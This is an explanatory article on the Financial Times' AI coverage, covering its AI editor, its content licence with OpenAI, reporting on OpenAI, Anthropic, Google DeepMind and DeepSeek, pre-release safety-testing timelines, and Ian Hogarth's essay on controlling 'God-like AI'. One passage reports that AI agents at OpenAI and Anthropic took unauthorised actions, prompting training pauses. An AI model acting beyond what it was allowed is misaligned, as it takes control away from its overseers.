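# How the Financial Times covers artificial intelligence

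## The FT's AI reporters and the paper's licence with OpenAI

The Financial Times (FT), a daily business newspaper founded in London in 1888, now writes about artificial intelligence in much of its coverage of companies, markets, economics and politics. Its reporters cover the companies that build AI models, the investors who fund them and the governments that try to regulate them. The FT created the post of AI editor in February 2023. In April 2024 it signed a contract that lets OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, use its articles, and it has since been doing business with a company that its reporters cover.

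### Owner and readers

The Japanese media company Nikkei bought the FT in 2015, for £844 million according to Flashes & Flames' *How FT became much more than a newspaper*. Roula Khalaf edits the paper. In September 2026 the FT put its paying readership at 1.9 million, up from 1.62 million in 2025, according to *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* by Charlotte Tobitt (2026) in the trade publication Press Gazette. The article also gives a figure of about 3.5 million for the wider FT Group, which includes 17 specialist titles and people who pay to attend conferences, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how many people can open an FT story about AI.

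Other papers have more readers than the FT. The Wall Street Journal had 4.29 million digital subscribers at the end of 2025, according to Tobitt (2026), in *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs*, while the FT had 1.47 million that year. The FT is unusual in how few of its subscribers pay for it themselves. Individuals made up only about a fifth of its subscribers in 2024, and the rest had access through company-wide deals, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024*. Many executives and investors therefore get the paper through their employer, and officials who deal with business have good reason to know what those people read.

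### The AI editor

The FT announced the AI post on 8 February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave it to Madhumita Murgia, until then its European technology correspondent. Her remit was the business, companies, policy and science of AI (Tobitt, 2023, *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*). Although her title was editor, she worked as the paper's lead AI correspondent and reported to the technology desk rather than having a desk of her own. She wrote for any part of the paper, planned the coverage with Murad Ahmed, then technology news editor, and advised other reporters, especially the technology reporters in San Francisco. Khalaf reasoned that AI cut across so many subjects that somebody had to concentrate on it.

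Murgia described the job in an interview with Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, which is excerpted in Roush (2023), *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor*. She said the job was to break news and to investigate how AI systems work, how industries would apply them and how they would affect business and society. She was most interested in the effect on daily life, "for better and worse". She expected correspondents everywhere to start encountering AI on their own beats, much as they had with cloud computing, and colleagues who covered media and education had already come to her with ideas. She had a global remit and hoped to connect those separate stories.

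A business newspaper's technology desk tends to treat AI first as an industry, with companies, products and rivals. In 2023 the FT kept that approach and added one person whose job was to cover AI more broadly.

Murgia studied biology at Oxford, worked there on AIDS vaccine research and then took a master's degree in science journalism at New York University. She worked at Wired UK and was technology editor of the Telegraph before joining the FT in 2016. She has also co-hosted the FT's technology podcast, Tech Tonic.

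Murgia's book *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* came out in 2024 and was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. She argues that algorithms already in everyday use are changing people's lives, and that the harm often falls on people far from Silicon Valley. She writes about low-paid workers who sort and label the data that AI systems learn from, and about people harmed by those systems' biases. Business papers usually focus their AI coverage on valuations and product launches instead. The book suggests that the FT's first AI editor came to the subject with an interest in harm that was already happening.

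### Who covers AI in 2026

On 17 November 2026, Chris Roush, who runs the journalism jobs site Talking Biz News, reported that the FT had promoted Murgia, its AI editor, to tech and AI news editor, in charge of its technology and AI news worldwide. Roush (2026), in *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*, names no successor as AI editor. Murgia moves from writing and advising to running the coverage, and the new title combines two subjects that the paper had separated in job titles in 2023.

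Other people on the desk changed jobs at about the same time. In October, Lachlan Cartwright of the newsletter Breaker reported that Ahmed, by then the technology editor, was leaving to become global media editor (quoted in Roush, 2026, *FT poaches from the WSJ, makes changes*). Dan Stewart became deputy technology news editor in November. He had been deputy head of longform, and had commissioned and edited investigations and the Big Read, the FT's page for long features (Roush, 2026, *FT taps Stewart as deputy tech news editor*). Higher up at the paper, Tom Braithwaite, who had run the newsroom for three years and had earlier worked for the FT in San Francisco, became deputy editor on 1 September. The announcement in InPublishing's *Financial Times announces senior newsroom appointments* lists the rapid growth of AI among the main stories of his years running the newsroom.

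According to Talking Biz News, Melissa Heikkilä joined the FT as AI correspondent from MIT Technology Review, and Cristina Criddle joined as a technology reporter from BBC News. Heikkilä had earlier covered AI for Politico Europe, so she brought experience of regulation as well as of the technology.

Other desks cover much of the AI news, because data centres and model training cost so much that AI companies' borrowing and share prices are news too. Robert Smith, who oversaw coverage of corporate debt, buyouts and private capital, became financial investigations editor in September 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Smith named financial investigations editor at FT*). Kaye Wiggins, a former private capital and US legal correspondent, became US investment editor in November (Roush, 2026, *FT names Wiggins its US investment editor*). Neither has AI in their job title, but a reporter who can read a bond document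 may learn more about an AI company's prospects than one who follows its product launches.

### How an exclusive is made

An exclusive, or scoop, is a report of facts that no other outlet has published. AI companies rarely volunteer details of unreleased models, talks with investors or quarrels between executives, so exclusives about them tend to start with information from an employee, investor, banker or official who will not speak on the record.

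The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) generally requires at least two sources for a story with contentious allegations. Rare exceptions need approval from the editor of the day before publication. If an investor tells an FT reporter that an AI company is raising money at a certain valuation, the reporter needs corroboration, but editors decide whether the valuation counts as a contentious allegation.

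The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021) had a broader rule, a "rule of thumb" of at least two *independent* sources for each story, contentious or not. In the example, two investors who both heard the valuation from the same banker would satisfy a literal reading of the 2024 rule but fail the older one. This does not show that the paper's practice got looser, because the 2021 code also sent staff to a fuller sourcing policy on the FT's intranet, where readers cannot see it, and the 2024 edition made the need for an editor's approval explicit.

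Next the reporter would normally take the claims to the company. The company may confirm or deny them, correct a detail or decline to comment. It may also spoil the scoop by rushing out its own announcement. The FT's code has no section on this step. The nearest provision is in the Editors' Code of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a British press regulator. The FT has adopted that code but has not joined IPSO. The provision entitles people to a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, which helps a company mostly after publication.

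FT reporters should name their sources in the published story where appropriate, and where they cannot, they should describe them as precisely as confidentiality allows. This rule leaves reporters a lot of discretion. They might attribute a number to "people familiar with the matter", which covers nearly anyone, or to "an investor in the company", which at least lets readers see who might gain from a high number.

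After the FT publishes a story, wire services such as Reuters write short versions that credit the paper, and other outlets run those. A dozen headlines can appear within an hour, all relying on the same two sources. The evidence improves only when another newsroom finds its own sources or the company confirms the fact.

A reader of an anonymously sourced story can see whether the company denied it, and can wait for a filing, an official announcement or a product release to confirm it. Waiting works well for stories about funding rounds, which usually close or collapse within months, but public evidence may never settle what executives said to each other in a meeting. The reader cannot find out who the sources were, whether they knew the facts at first hand, or what they wanted from the story.

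As an outside check, anyone dissatisfied with the FT's response to a complaint can go to the paper's Complaints Commissioner, who publishes the rulings. The paper also bars reporters from profiting from what they learn, which matters when a story about an AI company can move shares. Staff may not trade in shares they have recently written about or soon intend to write about, and they must list their investments in an internal register. Only senior editors, the Commissioner and an oversight panel can read the full register, so here too the public cannot check whether staff follow the rules.

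### What the OpenAI licence permits

On 29 April 2024 the FT became the first major UK-based news publisher to announce a content licence with OpenAI, as Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI*. A content licence is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles, usually for payment. OpenAI had already signed with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde and Prisa Media.

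The licence covers both display and training. When a ChatGPT user asks about something the FT has covered, ChatGPT can draw on the paper's stories in real time and show a short summary or quotation with a link to the article. OpenAI also uses FT articles to train its models. Readers cannot see this second use or click through from it to the FT, and OpenAI cannot readily take an article back out of a finished model if the contract ends.

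The joint announcement, reproduced in OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), was vague about training, describing the aim as improving the models' usefulness "by incorporating FT journalism". The FT's own reporters were more direct. The summary of their story in the Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024) begins by stating that OpenAI would train models on the paper's archive. OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood confirmed to Nieman Lab for *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) that the archive included articles behind the paywall. The deal did not cover Nikkei's other titles.

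Neither the FT nor OpenAI disclosed the price, and both declined to answer Nieman Lab's questions about terms. Other publishers' deals give only a rough idea of it. Bloomberg reported that Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, would get tens of millions of euros over three years. News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal, reportedly signed for more than $250 million, a figure repeated in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The FT is a much smaller business than News Corp, but even a modest fee could matter to it. A hypothetical £5 million a year would be less than 1% of the FT Group's 2025 revenue of £566 million but nearly a tenth of its £51.8 million operating profit.

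The FT is also OpenAI's customer and partner. Earlier in 2024 it had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, for all its employees, and the licence deal provided for the two companies to develop new AI products for FT readers together. Under the 2024 code, newsroom staff must not use generative AI to write articles or make other material for readers unless an internal panel approves the exception and the paper records it.

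John Ridding, then the FT Group's chief executive, defended the deal by arguing that AI companies ought to pay for what they use, that the FT would learn early how people find news through AI, and that users were better off if chatbots drew on reliable sources. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, spoke of finding ways for AI to "empower news organisations and journalists". Ridding had been less optimistic a month earlier, when he told Nieman Lab that generative AI would undermine the journalism it was trained on if it developed as its makers seemed to want. His two statements suggest that the FT expected to lose readers to AI companies and wanted to be paid as that happened.

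### The conflict of interest

A newspaper that earns money from a company has a reason to go easy on it. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, has called OpenAI's payments to publishers "pure lobbying" and in effect hush money, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*. He mainly means that a publisher with a licence is less likely to sue over copyright, which is more plausible than the claim that reporters will drop stories.

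Journalists at other licensed publishers have worried more about dependence. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes Damon Beres of The Atlantic, who called his employer's deal with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and Bryan Walsh of Vox, who recalled the industry's earlier hopes for Facebook and search traffic. Both criticised their employers in their employers' own pages, which is at least some evidence that a licence does not silence a newsroom. The problem of taking technology companies' money also predates these deals. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* treats the licences as a continuation of the Google and Facebook programmes that had been funding news organisations for years.

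The FT's public case for the deal focused on payment and attribution. It said little about independence beyond Ridding's line that the paper was committed to human journalism. The FT's editorial code addresses independence more generally, requiring that its journalists be free from interference by the owner. The code's section on conflicts of interest covers the conduct of individuals. It would require an FT reporter offered a £30 gift by OpenAI to decline it or give it to charity, but it has no rule for a contract between OpenAI and the FT itself.

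Disclosure is the usual remedy for a potential conflict of interest. On the day of the deal, The Next Web, a technology site the FT then owned, disclosed that ownership in the first sentence of its report, *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024). The main text of the FT's 2024 code does not require the paper's own reporters to mention the licence when they write about OpenAI, so editors decide whether to do so. Subscribers can check whether each story about OpenAI mentions it.

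The FT has continued to publish critical reports about OpenAI since signing the licence, which makes it hard to argue that the deal stops the paper from criticising the company. A subtler effect would be harder to detect, because people outside the paper don't see which stories its editors decide not to pursue.

No published study seems to have measured whether such licences change coverage. The closest research on the FT looks at how the paper tells readers and staff that it has used AI. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 FT managers and on internal documents. It found that the FT labels an AI feature more prominently when no journalist has checked the output, and that "commercial sensitivities" partly shape what the FT discloses. Liz Lohn was the FT's product director for AI at the time, and the FT had the right to review the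 final draft for sensitive information. The study is good evidence of how the managers think about disclosure, but it does not test whether FT reporters write differently about a business partner.

A proper test would compare the FT's coverage of OpenAI before and after April 2024 with coverage in papers that had no deal. A neutral paper would be hard to find. The Wall Street Journal's owner also has a licence with OpenAI, and The New York Times, which has none from that period, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and so had a financial interest too.

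## Reporting on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Later events have borne out some of the FT's reports on the leading AI companies and left others unsettled.

### Altman's removal and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days earlier the FT had published an interview, now a useful record of his plans at the time, in which Altman told Murgia that he hoped to raise much more money from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and that work on GPT-5 was under way. Once the crisis began, several outlets reported the same pressure from investors and employees, and few of the main facts were exclusive to the FT. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI,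 concluded in March 2024 that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety.

The FT broke more news about the restructuring that followed. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and capped what investors could earn from it, and by 2024 the company wanted a structure more familiar to investors. Its contract with Microsoft was an obstacle. Under it, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board decided the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. In December 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop this clause. In June 2025 it reported that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from the restructuring talks and rely on its existing contract.

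OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The published terms kept the AGI clause but made it much weaker. A panel of independent experts must now verify any claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms one. The FT had therefore identified a real point of negotiation almost a year early. Microsoft did not walk away, but the June report may still have been right, since a company can be ready to leave and then get terms it likes. However, a story like that also helps the side threatening to leave, and readers could not tell who had supplied it.

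The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally kept control, though people often describe the change as the end of nonprofit control. It kept the power to appoint the directors of the new for-profit company, along with about a quarter of its shares.

### The safety-testing report

On 11 April 2025, almost a year after signing its licence with OpenAI, the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Safety testing means checking a model before release for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Criddle's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, as Investing.com noted in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They told her that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers just days to assess new models, and that the tests had become less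 thorough.

Other outlets repeated the comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testers had six months for that model and sometimes less than a week for the new ones, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". A source quoted by Windows Central recalled "more thorough safety testing" when the technology mattered less. Another person, who had worked on GPT-4, told the FT that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If so, a one-week test could have missed them.

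OpenAI did not deny that testers had less time, but replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the near-final versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released.

Evidence from named organisations soon supported the FT's anonymous sources. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said it had received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April, five days after Criddle's story. METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

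However, the comparison with GPT-4 was loose. The six months ran roughly from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, and OpenAI spent that time making the model safer as well as testing it. Not every outside tester had access for the whole period. GPT-4 was also a large step up from earlier models, so testers had to invent many of their methods, which they could reuse in 2025. Outside testers had also faced short deadlines before 2025. In 2024, METR had about ten days with o1, an earlier reasoning model, which was too little time to fix the technical faults that were lowering the model's scores.

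How long testers get also depends on which testers are counted. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its 2024 launch. That weakens any suggestion that long tests ended with GPT-4, although it fits the claim that OpenAI cut testing time sharply the following year.

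A fairer comparison would follow the same kind of tester from one model to the next. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected such periods from published reports, including these:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
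| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

These figures suggest that the FT was right that the deadlines were short, but that "six months to days" overstated the fall. They also show that Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, gave outsiders about as little time as OpenAI did. A reader of the FT's story could easily have thought that short deadlines were a fault only of OpenAI, when they were common across the industry.

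### The framework that followed

Four days after the FT's story, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rules it sets itself for dangerous models. When a reporter asked about the FT's findings, a spokesperson pointed to this document and suggested that talk of reduced testing was unfair. OpenAI had been preparing the update for some time, so the story is very unlikely to have caused it.

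OpenAI's framework has two kinds of test. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests whose scores indicate whether the model may have crossed a danger threshold. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, are meant to check the automated results, and an internal committee can ask for one when it wants more evidence. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible". The rules set no minimum time for testing.

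OpenAI's stated reason for the change supports part of the FT's account. The company wrote that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. But the framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it, and a shorter round makes that lower bound less informative.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had also told the FT that the company was neglecting a promise to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training in a field such as virology to show how dangerous a determined user could make them. The new framework drops the general requirement for this testing and mentions fine-tuning as something testers might do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025)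 reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. Other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories.

o3 was the first model OpenAI launched under the new rules. OpenAI judged it to be below the "High" threshold, the level at which the framework requires strong safeguards before release. No public evidence shows that the short tests let a dangerous ability through, but a longer test is the most obvious way to find one.

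### OpenAI's research staff

Criddle returned to the balance between speed and caution in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), published on 3 February 2026, with ten current and former employees as sources. She reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that several senior people had left as a result, including Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, answered that long-term research was still central to the company and took up most of its computing power.

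Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can spend most of its computing power on research and still turn down the projects that particular researchers care about. Departures are easier to confirm than motives, and people who have left over a disagreement have reason to describe it in their own favour. The FT's report, which ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), also included someone who thought the shift made commercial sense. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that OpenAI's advantage now lay in its hundreds of millions of users and not in having the best model.

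The following month Criddle and Stephen Morris reported that OpenAI had put plans for an erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely, after staff and investors raised concerns. The story appears in a news digest headed *Meta eyes massive 20% workforce cut* (2026).

### Anthropic and its rivalry with OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has talked about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors. In June 2026, just after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models, the FT compared Anthropic's public communications with OpenAI's. It found that Anthropic had used the language of risk, regulation and restriction far more often that year, according to AI Brief's *FT asks whether Anthropic talked itself into an export ban* (2026). The AI scientist Yann LeCun and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI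 adviser, argued that Anthropic's own warnings had helped bring about the ban.

The FT based its finding on a word count of public documents, which anyone can repeat, rather than on anonymous sources. But the count is weak evidence for the critics' argument. Officials may have worried about what the models could do regardless of what Anthropic said about them, and a company with more dangerous models would also have more reason to write about danger. To show that Anthropic's language contributed to the ban, a reporter would need to know what persuaded the officials who imposed it.

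The two companies' leaders have quarrelled in public for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not hold hands for a group photograph at a summit with India's prime minister. The companies had nonetheless tested each other's models for safety.

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to cooperate more closely. Both had paused some training that summer after their AI agents took unauthorised actions, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. In the column *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) asked whether they would keep to it. CNA,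 a Singapore broadcaster that republishes some FT articles, carried the column on 15 September. Murgia argued that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a race towards ever more powerful models.

If Murgia is right, the promise to slow down depends on trust that the two companies mostly lack. Another explanation is that investors' money and competition with China would drive the race even if Altman and Amodei got on well. The labs' joint announcement does not show which explanation is right, because endorsing a slower pace is easy until one company has to delay a model while its rival releases one.

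The FT also reported that month on a rift among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic over their leaders' safety promises. The American news site Axios then reported on 2 October that leading researchers were in revolt at their own companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, Axios reported in late November that staff at both firms feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race first. The Axios reports support the FT's, but they do not show how many employees share the complaint, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

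### Google DeepMind's research papers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its reputation partly on publishing its discoveries. On 1 April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the FT that it had begun to hold research back. Seven current and former researchers described a tougher approval process, and some said generative AI papers it considered strategic could be delayed by six months. Former researchers said it was most reluctant to publish ideas that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

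Google DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. That reply contradicts almost nothing the researchers said. Companies also routinely delay publication to protect commercial secrets, and OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its best models two years earlier. Suppressing unflattering results would be more serious, because outsiders rely on published research to learn about a model's faults. A claim of suppression is also harder to check, because outsiders can't see papers that a company never releases.

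Later that month the FT reported that about 300 of the laboratory's London staff were seeking to join a trade union, partly in protest at the sale of its technology to military customers.

### DeepSeek and the distillation claim

In June 2024, when few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek, the FT profiled it as an AI company that had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and four days later the FT described how the small company had alarmed Silicon Valley. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. On 27 January, investors feared that AI might need fewer expensive chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

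Two days later Criddle and Eleanor Olcott reported in the FT that OpenAI had seen evidence of "distillation" by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build a competitor. A company that did so could avoid much of the cost of training a model from scratch to do the same things.

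OpenAI made this accusation on the record, so readers knew who was making it and what the company stood to gain, but it declined to give details of the evidence. The FT also reported that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation. Blocked accounts would show that the companies were suspicious before R1 made DeepSeek famous, but not how much data DeepSeek obtained or whether it used any in R1.

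American officials treated the claim as close to proven. Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had spoken of "substantial evidence" on Fox News the day before the FT's story. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee on China, citing information from OpenAI, said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee used the allegation to argue for tighter controls on technology exports to China. The apparent agreement between OpenAI, the FT and Congress therefore rested largely on evidence that OpenAI had not published.

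DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that V3 had learned from web pages that might contain text those models had generated. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. This accusation makes the original suspicion more plausible, although it concerns a different company's models and a later period.

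In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to coordinate against such copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A satirical SiliconSnark blog post, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Just Formed an Alliance* (2026), mocked the companies for objecting to this after learning from other people's work themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation breaks a contract while the dispute over training data is mainly about copyright. It is still relevant to the FT, which sells OpenAI the right to train on its articles.

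The FT's later reporting on Chinese AI has focused on chips. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export rules. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled chips was a losing proposition. The following month the FT reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from China's Huawei, and had returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Together the two stories suggest that DeepSeek, which had made investors doubt the need for so many American chips, could not easily do without them, at least in 2025.

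## AI risk and regulation: the Hogarth essay, the Bletchley summit and the opinion pages

The FT publishes four kinds of writing about AI risk. Its journalists write news reports, which present facts they have gathered. Its columnists write signed opinion pieces and often disagree with each other. Outsiders, including company founders and heads of government, write guest essays. Only the FT View, the paper's unsigned editorial, gives the FT's own opinion. Readers can easily confuse the four, and the paper's best-known piece on the subject is probably a guest essay by an investor.

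### Hogarth's essay

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the FT's weekend magazine ran an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who co-wrote the annual State of AI report. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) argued that a few private companies were racing, without democratic oversight, to build a technology they could not control. Hogarth had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

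Hogarth began by defining artificial general intelligence as a computer system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a person can. He thought the abbreviation AGI too bland and renamed it "God-like AI", which he described as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. The new name implies a machine that far surpasses people, but a machine could match them at every task without doing so. Hogarth acknowledged later in the essay that much of the argument over regulation depends on whether people expect AI to match humans or far surpass them.

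In the full text, which appears in Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth illustrated the speed of the race with the computing used to train the largest AI model. He wrote that it rose from 10¹⁶ operations in 2012 to 10²⁴ in 2022, a hundred-million-fold increase. The trend was real, but he made two errors in describing it. He gave the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, although the figures are for the total work done in training. He also equated 45,000 gigabytes of training data with "the entire internet", which is far larger.

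Work on safety had not grown nearly as much. Hogarth's 2021 State of AI report found fewer than 100 people at the main AGI laboratories working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Hogarth wrote, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they knew enough to calculate that it almost certainly would not. He argued that nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model, because developers grow these systems by training them and do not fully understand the result.

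Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and owned shares in Anthropic. He described Anthropic as being in the same race as its rivals, even though 42% of its team had worked on alignment in 2021. He said he would keep investing in safety research and narrowly useful AI, but no longer in companies that added to the race.

Hogarth proposed that legislators question AI executives under oath about their timelines, the security problems they had found and their confidence that they could align their systems. He also wanted two levels of regulation. Governments would treat narrow AI products much as they treat new drugs, which must pass trials. They would treat God-like AI as they treat research that makes viruses more dangerous, which they sometimes halt.

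Hogarth's most ambitious proposal was a thought experiment he called "The Island". Experts would try to build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave for commercial use only once its makers had proved it safe. His precedent was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly without a profit motive. He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips.

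### Objections to the essay

Some researchers thought Hogarth was worrying about the wrong risks. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute had already called the danger of God-like AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and money, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency and exploitative working conditions. Hogarth replied in the essay that present and future harms overlap, and that an industry with billions of dollars could afford to deal with both. His reply addresses the concern about money better than the one about attention, because ministers and legislators have limited time for AI.

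John Thornhill, an FT columnist and the founder of Sifted, an FT-backed site about start-ups, took up the dispute soon afterwards. In his column, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, he quoted the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who thought the two camps were mostly arguing about different things. One saw a fault in the technology and wanted a technical fix, while the other saw AI as part of a wider social and economic problem. Thornhill called the CERN plan smart but found it hard to imagine how anyone could set up such an agency quickly.

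CERN is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Its member states pooled their money because a large particle accelerator cost more than any of them wanted to pay alone, and they never had to outlaw private accelerators. The Island depends on a similar ban for AI, enforced by every country with enough chips. Hogarth played down the difficulty with China by arguing that the Communist Party would not let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American chip sanctions would hold Chinese laboratories back. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's R1 came close enough to the American models to weaken the second argument.

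As a shareholder in Anthropic, Hogarth might also have gained from rules that only rich laboratories could meet. But he disclosed the stake, and a plan to turn the leading companies into an intergovernmental laboratory would probably have cost him money.

### Hogarth's appointment

On 18 June 2023, about nine weeks after the essay, the British government named Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on the safety and use of advanced AI. He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building foundation models.

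Ministers had announced plans for the taskforce in March, before the essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt its creation. The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job, since it showed ministers an investor who understood the technology and wanted the state to step in, at a time when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was becoming interested in AI safety. But the timing is the main evidence for this, and Hogarth was already well known for the State of AI report.

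His specific proposals had less effect. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee that May, but the senators would probably have invited him because of ChatGPT even without the essay. Britain did not try to build an Island or to restrict access to chips. Hogarth's team began testing models built by companies, which requires those companies' cooperation.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

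Sunak held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no law required them to.

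The FT reported before the summit that Britain was pressing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for more access to the inner workings of their models. It also published the opposite view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in October that it was much too early to debate existential risk while nobody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. He expected early regulation to protect the biggest technology companies from competition.

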